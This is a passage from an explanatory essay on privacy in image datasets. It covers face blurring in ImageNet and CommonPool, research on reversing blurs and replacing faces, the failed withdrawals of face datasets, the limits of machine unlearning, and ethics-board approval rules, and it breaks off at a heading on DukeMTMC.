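The team has also blurred only the challenge subset, which is about a tenth of ImageNet. People pictured in the other nine tenths are protected only if the team happened to delete their category, and people in the challenge subset are protected only when users choose the blurred version. Few users seem to choose the cleaner version of the full dataset. Of the 65 pretrained models that Luccioni and Crawford checked, one was trained on it.

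### What the team could have done in 2009

One defence of the original release is that the tools to protect privacy did not exist. ImageNet describes 2009 as a time when object recognition "barely worked", and accurate face detection was hard too. But Google was already blurring faces on a large scale in Street View, its collection of street photographs, which it had first published without blurring. The Register's *Google trials Street View face-blurring tech* (2008) described tests in Manhattan after a year of development. *Large-scale Privacy Protection in Google Street View* (Frome, Cheung and colleagues, 2009) reported that the system blurred more than 89% of faces with no human help.

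Google had built this system for street scenes, and a university lab could not simply have borrowed it. Even at the same success rate, it would have left about 62,000 faces in the challenge subset exposed.

The ImageNet team already had workers looking at the pictures, and could have asked them whether a face was visible and whether the picture seemed to have been taken secretly. Prabhu and Birhane similarly argue that clear instructions to the workers would have kept out the worst pictures. The team could then have replaced many of the pictures that showed faces with other candidates.

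Replacement wouldn't work for categories like bridegrooms or volleyball, where nearly every picture has a face. For those, workers could have drawn boxes around the faces so that an ordinary filter could blur them. Even at the pace of COCO's workers, who did the slower job of tracing outlines, boxing 562,626 faces would take about 12,400 hours, or 15 minutes for each of ImageNet's 50,000 workers. That would have cost a significant amount of money, but it was a modest addition to a job of 160 million pictures.

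Blurring would not have undermined the research either. AlexNet's 2012 result cut the error rate by about nine points, while in the 2022 study blurring lowered the same network's top-five accuracy by only 0.3 points. Nobody knew this in 2009, and the team could reasonably have feared a bigger loss, but they could have tested blurring on a sample then or before any of the later challenges. They adjusted the challenge categories until 2014, so they had several good opportunities to swap in safer pictures.

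### What the precedent proves

The benefits of ImageNet were very large and arguably outweigh the known harm. Nobody has documented a case in which someone used ImageNet to blackmail or stalk a person in it, although such a case would be hard to trace. But the benefits count in favour of having published unblurred faces for twelve years only to the extent that they depended on those faces, and the team's own experiments with blurred faces indicate that they mostly didn't.

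The team could not have found the people in 14 million web pictures and asked for their consent, so requiring it would have meant a much smaller ImageNet or one with almost no people. Someone who thinks the dataset was worth having can defend the lack of consent on those grounds. That defence doesn't cover visible faces or photographs taken up women's skirts, which the team could have left out with little loss.

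ImageNet is also an unusually favourable case for repair after release. Its makers still held posts at Princeton and Stanford a decade later, had a grant from the US National Science Foundation for the label work, and could publish the repairs as research papers. Critics audited it because it was famous. Most datasets have none of these advantages, and even ImageNet's unblurred pictures were still available more than five years after the team said it would replace them. A student who releases a dataset of faces today and cites ImageNet as a precedent for fixing it later is counting on more attention and money than she is likely to get.

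## Do blurring and filtering protect the people in the pictures?

Obfuscation can fail because the software misses a face, or because it hides the face but leaves enough other detail for somebody to identify the person. In ImageNet, some faces stayed visible even after workers corrected the face detector's boxes by hand. CommonPool is about 9,000 times as large as the subset those workers worked on, so its makers relied on software alone.

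### Estimating the faces CommonPool missed

CommonPool's makers used a free face detector called SCRFD. In their own comparison, it detected 90.5% of faces, against 93.8% for Amazon's Rekognition, and about a quarter of what SCRFD marked wasn't a face. So they had reason to expect before release that it would miss roughly one face in ten.

Hong and colleagues checked what got through. In April 2025 they downloaded a random 0.1% of the dataset (12.8 million entries) with the default settings, which leave the blurring on. For the face test, they ran Rekognition on a smaller random sample of 100,000 pictures and found 1,445 in which it detected a face and SCRFD had detected none. The team looked at each of these and found 854 with real human faces, 357 with drawings or cartoons, and 234 false alarms.

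It is tempting to multiply 854 by 1,000, since the team had downloaded a thousandth of the dataset. That gives 854,000, which is far too low, because the 854 came out of 100,000 pictures and not out of 12.8 million. The calculation goes like this:

- Share of pictures with a missed face: 854 / 100,000 = 0.854%
- Scaled to the whole dataset: 0.00854 × 12.8 billion ≈ 109 million pictures
- Margin of error (95%): 1.96 × √(0.00854 × 0.99146 / 100,000) ≈ 0.057%, or about 7 million pictures
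- Range: 102 to 117 million pictures

The often-quoted 102 million is the bottom of the estimated range Hong and colleagues gave in the first version of their paper, in June 2025. The current version widens the range to 100–119 million, to allow for the several estimates the audit makes at once, and gives the figure as at least 100 million.

The figure counts pictures, not faces, and the true number is probably higher. It leaves out faces that both detectors missed, as well as some 1,500 pictures in the sample where SCRFD caught at least one face but Rekognition found more. However, many of CommonPool's links no longer work, so later users get fewer of the missed faces.

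Most of the missed faces are under 400 square pixels (about 20 by 20), too small for most people to identify a stranger. But the team also found many clear ones, including screenshots that showed profile pictures beside full names. Of the 854 pictures, 155 came with a location, 52 with a name, and 48 plainly showed a child under 13. Scaling up the 52 in the same way gives roughly 6.7 million pictures with an unblurred face and a name in the image or caption. These figures assume that users leave the optional blurring on.

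When fewer than 1% of pictures contain a miss, finding them by hand is practical in a small dataset but not in one as large as CommonPool. In a lab's collection of 50,000 photographs, the same rate would mean about 430 pictures, which a student could find by looking through the whole set. One person checking CommonPool at a picture a second, without sleeping, would need 400 years.

Curators can at least run more than one detector. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026) reports that SCRFD alone found no face in 14.9% of test images, and adding a second detector cut this to 3.4%. The faces were synthetic and some images imitated security-camera stills, so neither rate carries over to web photographs, but the improvement was large for very little work.

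### Whose faces the software misses

Hong and colleagues compared 400 pictures with a face the software missed and 400 with a face it caught. The missed faces were smaller, darker and, according to Rekognition's age estimates, younger. "Darker" refers to pixel brightness, which depends on lighting as well as skin, so this comparison alone doesn't establish that the software fails some groups more often.

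Other work also suggests this. *WIDER-FAIR* (2026), a relabelled version of a standard face detection dataset, reviews earlier studies and reports that in all of them face detectors tended to do worse on people with dark skin. The results for women and men conflicted. *FACET* (2023) found the same pattern for skin tone in software that detects whole people, which did best on the lightest tone and worst on the two darkest.

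A dark-skinned passer-by is therefore more likely than a light-skinned one to remain visible in a dataset described as face-blurred. The same passer-by may also be more likely to be misidentified. On security camera stills and video, the 2026 forensic study found that recognition software confused two different people two to three times as often as average when the faces were Afro-Caribbean, Indonesian, or South or Southeast Asian. The differences were negligible on passport photographs, but pictures of passers-by in datasets are much more like security camera stills. When a curator publishes only an average miss rate, these people learn little about their own risk.

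### What a blur leaves behind

Blurring spreads the detail of a face around without deleting all of it. Pixelation deletes detail by replacing each coarse block of the face with its average colour. A block with pixel values of 10 and 30 and a block with values of 20 and 20 both become 20, and you can't tell from the result which one it was.

In *Privacy Blur*, Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan and colleagues at Meta (2025) measured the difference. They tested the blurring code from the ImageNet face study. Trying to identify real people would have invaded those people's privacy, so the researchers hid handwritten digits and house numbers instead, tried to reverse the obfuscation, and checked how often software could read the result. The table gives the percentage it read correctly.

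| How the digit was hidden | Handwritten digits, before → after reversal | House numbers, before → after reversal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blur at ImageNet's strength | 47.8 → 79.8 | 56.8 → 84.2 |
| Stronger blur | 12.9 → 58.8 | 29.6 → 55.4 |
| Pixelation, 4 × 4 blocks | 23.5 → 23.4 | 25.9 → 25.9 |
| One average colour | 5.6 → 5.6 | 19.6 → 19.6 |

The same software read 98.8% and 94.5% of the unhidden digits. Reversal recovered most of what the ImageNet blur had hidden but nothing of what pixelation had hidden. The test makes the attack easier by assuming the attacker knows exactly which code and settings produced the blur, though some dataset makers do publish theirs. A digit has only ten possible values, so being able to read one doesn't imply being able to recognise a face.

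*Restoring Gaussian Blurred Face Images for Deanonymization Attacks* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that identified 95.9% of people whose faces had been blurred too heavily for a human to recognise, provided that a reference collection of 28,000 images included other photographs of them. When the person was missing from the collection, the system could not identify them, but it could still produce a clear face resembling the original, which a friend or employer might recognise. The researchers used public sets of portraits, so the 95.9% figure is a poor guide to how well the system would identify a face 20 pixels wide in the background of a street scene.

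Past research gives reason not to trust a blur just because it looks safe today. *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning* (2016) reported matching a blurred face to the right person out of 40 more than half the time, compared with 2.5% for random guessing. *How important are faces for person re-identification?* (2020) still held that strong blurring effectively removed the detail of a face, and that sharpening software could only invent a plausible replacement. The 2025 results contradict that, at least for people whose other photographs are available.

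A published picture keeps the same blur while recognition software improves and the number of photographs to compare it with grows. Much of the improvement comes from people who aren't trying to identify anyone. *Fantômas* (2022) points out that blurring and pixelation resemble the flaws in photographs from bad cameras, so general photo-repair tools can also improve recognition of hidden faces.

Curators could avoid most of this by covering faces completely, with little loss of accuracy. Mahloujifar and colleagues trained the same network on four versions of ImageNet. Its first guess was right 75.9% of the time with the original faces, 75.0% with blurred ones, 75.4% with one average colour in place of each face, and 75.1% with black boxes. When the task was estimating the position of people's bodies, every method lowered the score by between one and two and a half points, and black boxes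 did slightly worse than the others. For most purposes, then, a curator who blurs faces instead of covering them gives up privacy for a nicer-looking picture.

### Recognising someone without the face

Even a black box over the face leaves a person's hair, clothes, build, companions and surroundings visible. In *Faceless Person Recognition; Privacy Implications in Social Media* (2016), Oh, Benenson and colleagues trained software to recognise people in social media photographs with their heads obscured, and concluded that a handful of tagged photographs was enough to threaten someone's privacy.

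Face blurring may work when the viewer is a stranger, but it gives no protection when the viewer knows the person, according to an online experiment with 47 participants cited in *Pixelation is NOT Done in Videos Yet* (2019). *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible* (2025) treats recognition by acquaintances as a useful feature, since people sharing photographs may want their friends, but not software, to recognise them.

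Blurring the face of the woman leaving the clinic protects her best against the viewers who matter least to her. A stranger in another country who downloads the dataset probably has no interest in her. She might want to keep the visit from a colleague, a relative or a former partner, who would recognize her coat and the way she stands.

Captions can undo blurring too. Hong and colleagues found 142 CommonPool entries that gave someone's full name together with their religion, race or sexual orientation, and 139 of these showed a face. The face detector SCRFD had marked a face in only 119 of the 139, so the other 20 show an unblurred face beside the name. Even when the software blurs the face, it leaves the name in the caption, so readers can still identify the person. Some of these people were celebrities, but one was a high school student whom a news site had interviewed about attending a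 queer event.

Cameras also write hidden data into photo files. In the audited 0.1% of CommonPool, 102,000 pictures had location tags. The auditors checked 5,000 of these and found exact coordinates in 28.6%, which scales to roughly 29 million pictures in the full dataset. About 6% of the pictures with exact coordinates also carried a full name. The name may often be the photographer's, but the coordinates show where everyone in the picture was. Although these tags are easy to remove, CommonPool's download tool extracts and saves them for every picture.

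Some pictures expose people without showing a face. CommonPool's makers had filtered it for sexual and other toxic content, but this does not remove personal documents. The team found credit cards with their security codes, driving licences, passports, social security numbers and children's birth certificates. After removing fakes and illegible pictures, it also found 805 CVs and cover letters. It matched 168 of these to a real person by finding a public profile with the same name and at least three other details in common.

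Multiplying by 1,000 is correct here because the team had searched all 12.8 million entries. This gives about 168,000 CVs of identifiable people, with a range of 136,000 to 200,000. Some included home addresses, disabilities, criminal records or the birth dates of the applicant's children. There are surely more, because both the search and the tools for detecting personal information worked mainly in English.

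### Replacing the face

A newer approach replaces each face with a generated one that belongs to no real person. This is useful for training because the picture still contains something that looks like a face. *DartBlur Privacy Preservation With Detection Artifact Suppression* (2023) cites a finding that face detectors trained on blurred faces perform poorly on clear ones, which makes them of little use in cameras.

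Estimates of how well face replacement hides people vary widely between studies. *Secure and reversible face anonymization with diffusion models* (2025) compared three existing replacement methods using three recognition programs. The programs matched people correctly 91% to 99.6% of the time on the original photographs and 0.1% to 1.7% of the time on the replaced faces. In October 2026, *How Private is Private?* tested 12 methods, including G²Face, one of those three. G²Face was among seven methods that each hid at most 27% of faces.

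Part of the gap probably comes from what each test compared. The 2026 benchmark checks whether software can match an altered face to the original photograph, which is easier than matching it to a different photograph of the same person. But according to the benchmark, earlier results were also due to testing against a single, often outdated, recognition program.

Only three of the 12 methods hid more than 90% of faces. Two of those only make small changes to the pixels that confuse recognition software, so a human viewer still sees nearly the same person. The third, CIAGAN, replaces the face but scored 0.08 out of 1 for keeping the eyes, nose and mouth where they were. No method was both private and useful on all the measures. The methods worked about equally well across genders and ethnicities, so the unequal protection seems to come mostly from detection.

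Replacing the whole body also covers clothes and build. *Towards Context-Aware Image Anonymization with Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) tested this on pictures of pedestrians from surveillance cameras. Software with access to the original footage tried to find each person among 5,332 anonymised pictures. Its first choice was right 33.4% of the time after an older replacement method and 16.9% after the new one. Blurring lowered the rate to 9.4%, which is still far above chance, but badly degraded the pictures.

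Some of the protection may also depend on flaws in the matching software. *Context-Aware Full Body Anonymization using Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) found that such software relied so much on colour that a slight colour shift could cause errors, which better software might avoid.

Replacing a face with a generated one carries risks that covering it with a black box doesn't. The new face may resemble a real stranger, who would then appear to have been where the photo was taken. *Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey of the field, therefore requires that a replacement face match no other person. Some methods are reversible by design, so that someone with a key can restore the original, for example for a court or a medical audit. If a lab used such a method on a public dataset, it would have to protect the key, because anyone who obtained it could restore the original faces. Generators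 are also slow on large collections, and their makers train them on photographs of real people, who may not have agreed to that either.

All of these failures can also happen to a lab that blurs before release. Releasing the pictures only makes the mistakes harder to correct.

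## Can a later fix reach the copies already made?

A later fix can reach existing copies only in part. Earlier users keep the old files, but they could choose to stop using them. To find out whether they do, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, reviewed 946 papers that cite any of three datasets of faces and people or their derivatives (new datasets and models made from them).

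### Two withdrawals and the year after

The creators of two of the three datasets had withdrawn them. MS-Celeb-1M, which Microsoft researchers published in 2016, held about 10 million images of "celebrities", many of whom were fairly ordinary people. DukeMTMC, from the same year, was video of people on the Duke University campus, filmed in breach of the ethics board's guidelines. It was made to test software that follows people from one camera to the next.

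In 2019 researchers and journalists reported that companies tied to mass surveillance were using both datasets, and both disappeared from their official websites. Peng and colleagues date the withdrawals to April 2019, while Scheuerman and colleagues date them to June. Either way, any paper published in 2020 came out at least six months after the withdrawals.

For each of these two datasets, Peng and colleagues read about a fifth of the papers citing it or its derivatives, and noted which version of the data each paper used. The table covers the papers from 2020.

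| What the 2020 papers used | DukeMTMC | MS-Celeb-1M |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The original dataset | 1 | 11 |
| A derivative dataset | 72 | 17 |
| A model already trained on it | 0 | 26 |
| Total in the sample | 73 | 54 |
| Estimate for all papers (total × 5) | 365 | 270 |

Sampling error alone could put the estimates off by about 75 uses for DukeMTMC and 65 for MS-Celeb-1M. Peng and colleagues treat all their counts as lower bounds because they could not find every derivative and looked only at published research.

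Some of these uses are innocent, since research published in early 2020 had often started before the takedown, and the researchers may never have heard about it. But use did not appear to be dying out. Scheuerman and colleagues give yearly citation counts for four withdrawn datasets, including MegaFace and Tiny Images, which both closed in June 2020.

| Citations | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
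| DukeMTMC | 337 | 405 | 552 |
| MS-Celeb-1M | 239 | 337 | 394 |
| MegaFace | not given | 180 | 166 |
| Tiny Images | not given | 148 | 145 |

Citation counts can overstate use, though, because many of the later citations of Tiny Images probably concern the scandal. They can also miss use. In Peng and colleagues' sample, 142 papers used DukeMTMC-ReID, the most popular derivative of DukeMTMC, and 63 of them did not cite the original dataset. The citation counts therefore show continued interest, but Peng and colleagues' sample is better evidence of continued use.

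### How the pictures got away

The simplest way to get a dataset after it has been taken down is from a mirror, a copy on somebody else's server. When Peng and colleagues looked, MS-Celeb-1M was still available from Academic Torrents, a file-sharing site for researchers, and from the Internet Archive. People also asked each other for copies. One person on Reddit needed DukeMTMC for a thesis because the papers on the topic all used it. Another mentioned the privacy investigation and asked in the same post where else to download the data.

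Derivatives are a bigger problem. Peng and colleagues found 41 derivatives of the three datasets, of which 35 were new datasets and six were families of trained models. DukeMTMC-ReID consists of images of individual pedestrians cropped from the Duke video, apparently by an entirely automated process, to test re-identification. It stayed online after the original was taken down, and it accounts for 63 of the 73 uses in 2020. In an earlier blog post, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan called the removal of DukeMTMC "only a cosmetic response". Another derivative, Occluded-DukeMTMC, went offline, but its makers' script for rebuilding it from DukeMTMC-ReID stayed online.

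A withdrawal can also fail because the pictures came from an older dataset that is still available. The University of Washington built MegaFace from faces in YFCC100M, a collection of Flickr material. A third dataset, DiveFace, drew on MegaFace. When MegaFace closed, the DiveFace team pointed its users to the same pictures in YFCC100M.

Trained models can spread without anyone sharing the images. A developer who wants face recognition can download a network already trained on MS-Celeb-1M and use it as it is or train it a little further. The developer may not know which dataset the network was trained on. Peng and colleagues found 21 repositories offering such models on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and 20 still worked.

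Licence terms can get lost when a dataset is copied. Microsoft allowed only non-commercial research with MS-Celeb-1M and forbade redistribution, but the licence disappeared with the website. Of the 21 model repositories, three kept a non-commercial condition, nine had licences that permit commercial use, and nine had no licence. The Duke team's licence explicitly required derivatives to carry the same terms, and all four derivative datasets that Peng and colleagues could check did. Clear wording therefore helps, but a ban on commercial use does not stop governments from using the data for surveillance.

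A small recent check suggests that images are still copied between datasets without credit to the source. *DIPBox* (2026) screened more than 74 brain tumour datasets on Hugging Face and examined eight closely. It found exact duplicate images among them, more often in datasets with permissive or unspecified licences. None of the dataset descriptions named an earlier dataset as the source.

### What the creators told people

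Microsoft told the *Financial Times* that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M "because the research challenge is over", and the dataset's website afterwards held only filler text. The Duke website stopped loading. One of the Duke dataset's creators apologised in the student newspaper, which researchers in other countries were unlikely to see. Neither team asked anyone to stop using the data. Someone who followed a dead link could reasonably have assumed that a server had failed and looked for a mirror.

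The MIT team behind Tiny Images withdrew the dataset instead of fixing it. In a notice reprinted by TNW (2020), the team said the 80 million pictures were too small and too many to check by hand for offensive ones. It said the dataset would not return and asked people to "refrain from using it in future and also delete any existing copies".

It is hard to tell how many people complied, since nobody had a list of who held copies. The best-known derivative, CIFAR-10, survived and remains a standard test. It is a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, drawn from Tiny Images and given new labels. *LoReUn* (2025), a paper on making models forget data, ran its experiments on it. CIFAR-10 poses little privacy risk because its categories don't include people, but a derivative full of faces would have survived in the same way.

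A clear withdrawal notice is still worth publishing because it helps other people enforce rules against using the dataset. CVPR's rule against withdrawn datasets, for example, is hard to apply when a dataset's makers never announced that they had withdrawn it. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) describes an investigation that traced six popular datasets still in use after their withdrawal, which it calls "zombie datasets".

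### What a trained model keeps

Suppose everybody did delete their copies. The models they had already trained would stay exactly as they were. A neural network contains millions of numbers, called weights, that determine its output. Training software feeds it a few pictures at a time and after each batch adjusts the weights by a rule like this:

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

At each training step, the gradient measures how much the network's error on a batch of pictures would grow if each weight increased slightly. Each step starts from weights that all the earlier batches have shaped. Even a developer who had saved the exact adjustment for one batch couldn't remove that batch's influence by subtracting the adjustment later, because the later adjustments would have been different without it.

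One face among ten million usually has a tiny effect on a trained model, and nobody can look the person up in the weights. But models sometimes memorise individual items, which Scheuerman and colleagues consider especially worrying when the data includes names or personal records. People may also object to helping improve a surveillance product, even if nobody could recover their faces from it.

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove this influence. In exact unlearning, as *PeriUn* (2026) explains it, the developer deletes the pictures and trains a new model from scratch on the rest. This works, but it is often too expensive. In approximate unlearning, the developer alters the existing model so that it behaves as the retrained one would. If researchers can afford to retrain a small model, they can measure how close the approximation comes. A common score does this with three groups of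 pictures: those to forget, those to keep and new ones for testing. For each group, the researchers calculate the gap in accuracy between the altered model and the retrained one:

score = (1 − gap on forgotten) × (1 − gap on kept) × (1 − gap on new)

With gaps of 5, 1 and 2 percentage points, the score is 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.98, or about 92 out of 100. A retrained model that never saw a photograph of a dog will usually still recognise the dog, so the goal is not to make a model get the forgotten pictures wrong. A model that failed on exactly the deleted photographs would reveal that it had trained on them.

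### Whether unlearning works

Recent evaluations mostly find that unlearning removes less of the training data's influence from a model than it appears to. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) examined how retrained models respond to pictures left out of their training, and used this to build a better membership test, which guesses whether a picture was in the training data. The test exposed weaknesses in existing unlearning methods for image classifiers.

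*Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) examined how networks represent a picture internally before choosing an answer. Because two models retrained on the same data differ somewhat by chance, the study compared each altered model with a group of retrained ones. The altered models often passed the usual tests on their answers, but many differed internally from the retrained models by more than the retrained models differed from each other. Further training could also bring some of the information back.

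*An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) is more encouraging, since it reports a family of methods that removes information from these internal representations too. For one comparison model, the researchers took a network pretrained on ImageNet and trained it only on the categories they wanted to keep. The network never gave a missing category as its answer, but a simple classifier that read its internal features could still identify those categories about 97% of the time on CIFAR-10. The network had probably learned to tell ships from frogs during pretraining, which is a general skill and not a memory of anyone's picture. Still, a developer who retrains only the last stage leaves in place what the network learned from the pretraining data.

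Researchers usually can't make this comparison for image generators, which produce pictures from written prompts. *LoReUn* left the retrained model out of its tests on generators because retraining such large models is impractical. Instead, researchers try to remove a concept and check whether the generator still produces it. *Compensation-free Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models by Eliminating the Mutual Information* (2026) lists artistic styles and objects as the main targets. *Unlearn in Context* (2026) also covers celebrities, using prompts built around the celebrity's name. These methods offer little to the woman outside the clinic because no prompt refers to her.

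Even for named concepts, erasing has side effects and may not last. Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026), in *Erasure or Erosion?*, tested methods for removing nudity from the widely used generator Stable Diffusion 1.4. The most thorough methods often made the model worse at counting objects, placing them correctly and giving each one the right attributes, and those that preserved these abilities often failed to erase reliably. Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues (2026), in *eval-unlearn*, compared twelve techniques on nudity and also found significant trade-offs between accuracy and image quality. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which further training brought erased content back for every method examined.

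A curator who deletes someone's picture therefore can't promise to remove its influence on existing models unless the developers agree to retrain them. Retraining may be a reasonable request for small classifiers, but for large generators it is expensive enough that developers will rarely do it for one person.

### LAION-5B

The most serious attempt to recall a large image dataset, LAION-5B, began in December 2023. The dataset was a list of more than 5.85 billion web links with captions, compiled by the non-profit LAION, which stresses that it offered no images. Developers used it to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, reported that some of the links led to child sexual abuse material. According to 404 Media, he found 3,226 suspected cases, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008.

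LAION took the dataset down on 19 December and urged everyone who had a copy to delete it or remove the suspect material. After a discussion with Hamburg's data protection commissioner, LAION added to its notice, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, that holders must delete the illegal data immediately.

LAION (2024) took eight months to repair the dataset. It obtained about 16 million fingerprints of known illegal images and links from child protection organisations in Britain and Canada. These fingerprints are short codes that software calculates from files, so LAION could compare them without opening any picture. It removed 2,236 matching links, up to 399 links that Human Rights Watch had reported because they might reveal private information about children, and about 65 million entries that its filters rated as very probably unsafe. The cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, came out on 30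 August 2024, and users must now state their affiliation to get it.

LAION seems too confident in calling 2,236 an upper limit on the links to known illegal material. It reasons that many of the links were probably dead, but the fingerprints it used match only identical files, so they miss any image that has been resized or recompressed. The 65 million extra removals may have included some of these images.

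LAION also made it easier for others to clean their copies, since a lab can compare its old version with the new list and delete any entry that is no longer there. The two versions differ by tens of millions of mostly harmless entries, so comparing them doesn't reveal which ones are illegal. Publishing only the 2,236 links would have shown people where to find illegal images. Curators who remove people on request have a similar problem, because a short list of removals draws attention to the people who wanted to be left alone.

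But LAION could only ask labs to do this. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* notes that it is hard to clean an open dataset or stop its distribution when no central authority hosts the data.

The cleaned list did not change existing models either. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Thiel praised it and said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models". One of these, an older version of Stable Diffusion, stayed on Hugging Face until the day before the re-release. The company Runway removed it days after a Berkeley researcher asked why it was still public, and described the removal as a planned retirement of old models.

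It is unclear how much the illegal images contributed to Stable Diffusion. In Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023), the model's developer, Stability AI, says it had filtered the LAION data before training. Runway's removal of Stable Diffusion 1.5 also had limited effect, at least among researchers, since the unlearning benchmark in the 2026 *Compensation-free* paper still uses that version.

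LAION had two advantages that a dataset of ordinary street photographs would lack. Possessing child sexual abuse images is a crime in many countries, so people holding copies had a strong reason to delete them. Child protection organisations had also spent years collecting fingerprints of known images, and nobody keeps such a list for passers-by. When children's pictures were legal but put their privacy at risk, Human Rights Watch had to find the links itself, and it found 399 in a collection of billions.

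### What would make recall work

A lab that wants to recall a dataset needs to know who has it. Zhao and colleagues recommend making users register before they download, as ImageNet does, so that curators can trace use. The lab could then ask every registered user to confirm that they had deleted or replaced the files. But most of the datasets that Scheuerman and colleagues studied required no agreement, and the team found no public list of users for the rest. Contacting registered users would miss people who got a copy from a colleague, but it would reach many of the labs that publish.

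Users also need to know which version they have. Peng and colleagues found that none of the 38 datasets they examined had a permanent identifier, like the fixed codes journals give articles. In 42 of 446 papers, they could not tell which dataset was used, or whether one was used at all. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) gives the example of Iris, a small, famous table of flower measurements that circulated for years in versions with different numbers. The paper recommends version numbers, and a withdrawal notice where people used to download the data. The catalogue PapersWithCode put such a warning on its Tiny Images page. The notice should also keep the old licence visible, so that owners of derivatives know what they agreed to.

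Researchers often stick with an old version because they need to compare their results with earlier ones. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) describes a way to reduce this problem. When its curators have to remove an image, they replace it with one of similar content, size and visual quality from a reserve of about 25 million, so the dataset as a whole barely changes. Zhao and colleagues suggest that curators of smaller datasets also hold back some spare images. This works better for photographs of bridges than for a tracking dataset, where replacing one person means replacing that person in every camera view.

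Hosts could do more than curators. None of the 38 datasets was in a shared repository, so no outside body could mark it as withdrawn or stop others from uploading it again. A large host such as Hugging Face could compare fingerprints, as LAION did, to block new uploads that contain files from a withdrawn dataset. Exact fingerprints would catch unaltered copies but not a derivative like DukeMTMC-ReID, whose makers cropped every image. To catch derivatives, the host would need looser matching and someone to check the results. Hosts could also require anyone who uploads a model to name its training data, so that a withdrawal at least produces a warning on the model's page.

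Terms of use could cover what people build from a dataset. Peng and colleagues suggest that creators state whether restrictions apply to models trained on the data, and require permission for any derivative that isn't on an approved list. Answering those requests would add to maintenance work, for which creators already get little credit.

Crawford and Paglen argue that when datasets disappear, nobody can study the systems that learned from them, which is a reason not to delete everything. A restricted archive would address most of that concern if it let approved researchers examine the data on its own computers but not take copies.

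Most of these measures have to be in place on the day of release. A lab can write a good withdrawal notice ten years later, but it can't identify the people who downloaded the files anonymously or add conditions to a licence that thousands of users have already accepted.

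## What do research ethics boards require, and does it cover images taken from the web?

University researchers who study people normally need approval from a research ethics board before they begin, so protection comes before release. But the same rules exempt much research on public information, so a lab can often collect millions of faces from the web without applying to a board.

### Why boards review first

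In the United States, the main rules are in a federal regulation known as the Common Rule. *Protection of Human Subjects*, on the government's online regulations site, eCFR, gives the text as of June 2026. A board must have at least five members, including at least one with no other tie to the institution and at least one whose concerns are mainly non-scientific. The board can approve a study, require changes or reject it. When a federal agency funds a study that needs review, researchers may "under no condition" start before the institution has certified the board's approval.

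Canadian universities follow TCPS 2, the joint policy of the country's three federal research funders. Government of Canada's *TCPS 2* (2022) requires a board's approval before research on living people begins. Under its chapter on boards, Government of Canada's *Governance of Research Ethics Review* (2022), researchers need this approval before they recruit anyone, collect data or get access to data, even for a pilot study. They may visit a site and set up equipment beforehand, but if they later want to use what they gathered from people there, they must tell the board and explain any plans for seeking consent.

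Boards review a study before it begins because the researcher can still change most of what they judge. Under the Common Rule, a board must find that the design doesn't expose people to unnecessary risk and that the remaining risk is reasonable given what the study could teach. It must also check the plans for consent and, where appropriate, for privacy. If the student photographing parked cars had applied to a board, one member might have suggested working on a Sunday, when the clinic was closed. Another might have asked her to publish only the part of each photograph that shows a car. Either change would have been easy when she applied, but neither would help the woman photographed at the clinic door once 400 groups have the photographs.

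Under guidance from HHS, the US health department, researchers must also get approval before they change an approved study. The exception is a change that removes an apparent immediate hazard to the people in the study, which researchers can make first and report promptly. Canada has a similar rule that specifically covers changes to privacy measures. A lab that finds unblurred faces in a dataset it had promised to blur could therefore probably take the files offline at once and tell the board afterwards. It would have to ask the board before opening a restricted dataset to everyone. The rules therefore leave room for adding protection late as an emergency repair, but a plan to release first and blur later would be hard to reconcile with the requirement to avoid unnecessary risk.

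### Can a board approve a study afterwards?

Research ethics boards in the United States can't approve research after it has started. UC Santa Barbara's *Data Collection without IRB Approval* (2015), a university policy last revised in 2021, explains that federal regulations allow approval only before the research starts. Southern Illinois University Edwardsville (2022) tells its researchers the same thing.

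This has a practical reason as well as a legal one. A board that reviews a finished study can't ask for a safer design, and the participants have already faced any risks. Approval at that stage would mostly help the researcher, who may need it to publish.

The University of the West of England (UWE, 2020) allows retrospective approval in narrow circumstances. The case must involve an "innocent party", such as a student whose supervisor failed to apply, and it must be clear that the committee would have approved the study without conditions. The committee can still refer the supervisor for misconduct. Few datasets of unblurred faces would meet the second requirement, because a careful committee would probably have set conditions on their release.

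According to its ethics statement, *As Steady as a Rock!*, a study of a sports club for primary school children with behavioural problems, began before Maastricht University in the Netherlands had a committee for research of that kind. The new committee refused to approve the study retrospectively, but it assessed the finished work and found that it met the university's current standards. A computer vision lab could ask for the same assessment of an old dataset. The original release would still be unapproved, but the lab might learn what to fix.

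Universities also differ on what happens to data that researchers gathered without approval. Southern Illinois requires them to destroy it. The board at Santa Barbara can't order this but can recommend it to senior officials. It can require researchers to collect the data again, notify the participants, ask for their consent to use the data, or tell journal editors that the researchers had no approval. According to the Government of Canada's *Roles and Responsibilities*, the institution decides what to do with the data and should take the board's advice on limiting harm to participants. Most of these remedies suit a small survey better than a set of street photographs, because the researchers who collected the photographs don't know whom to notify.

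### DukeMTMC

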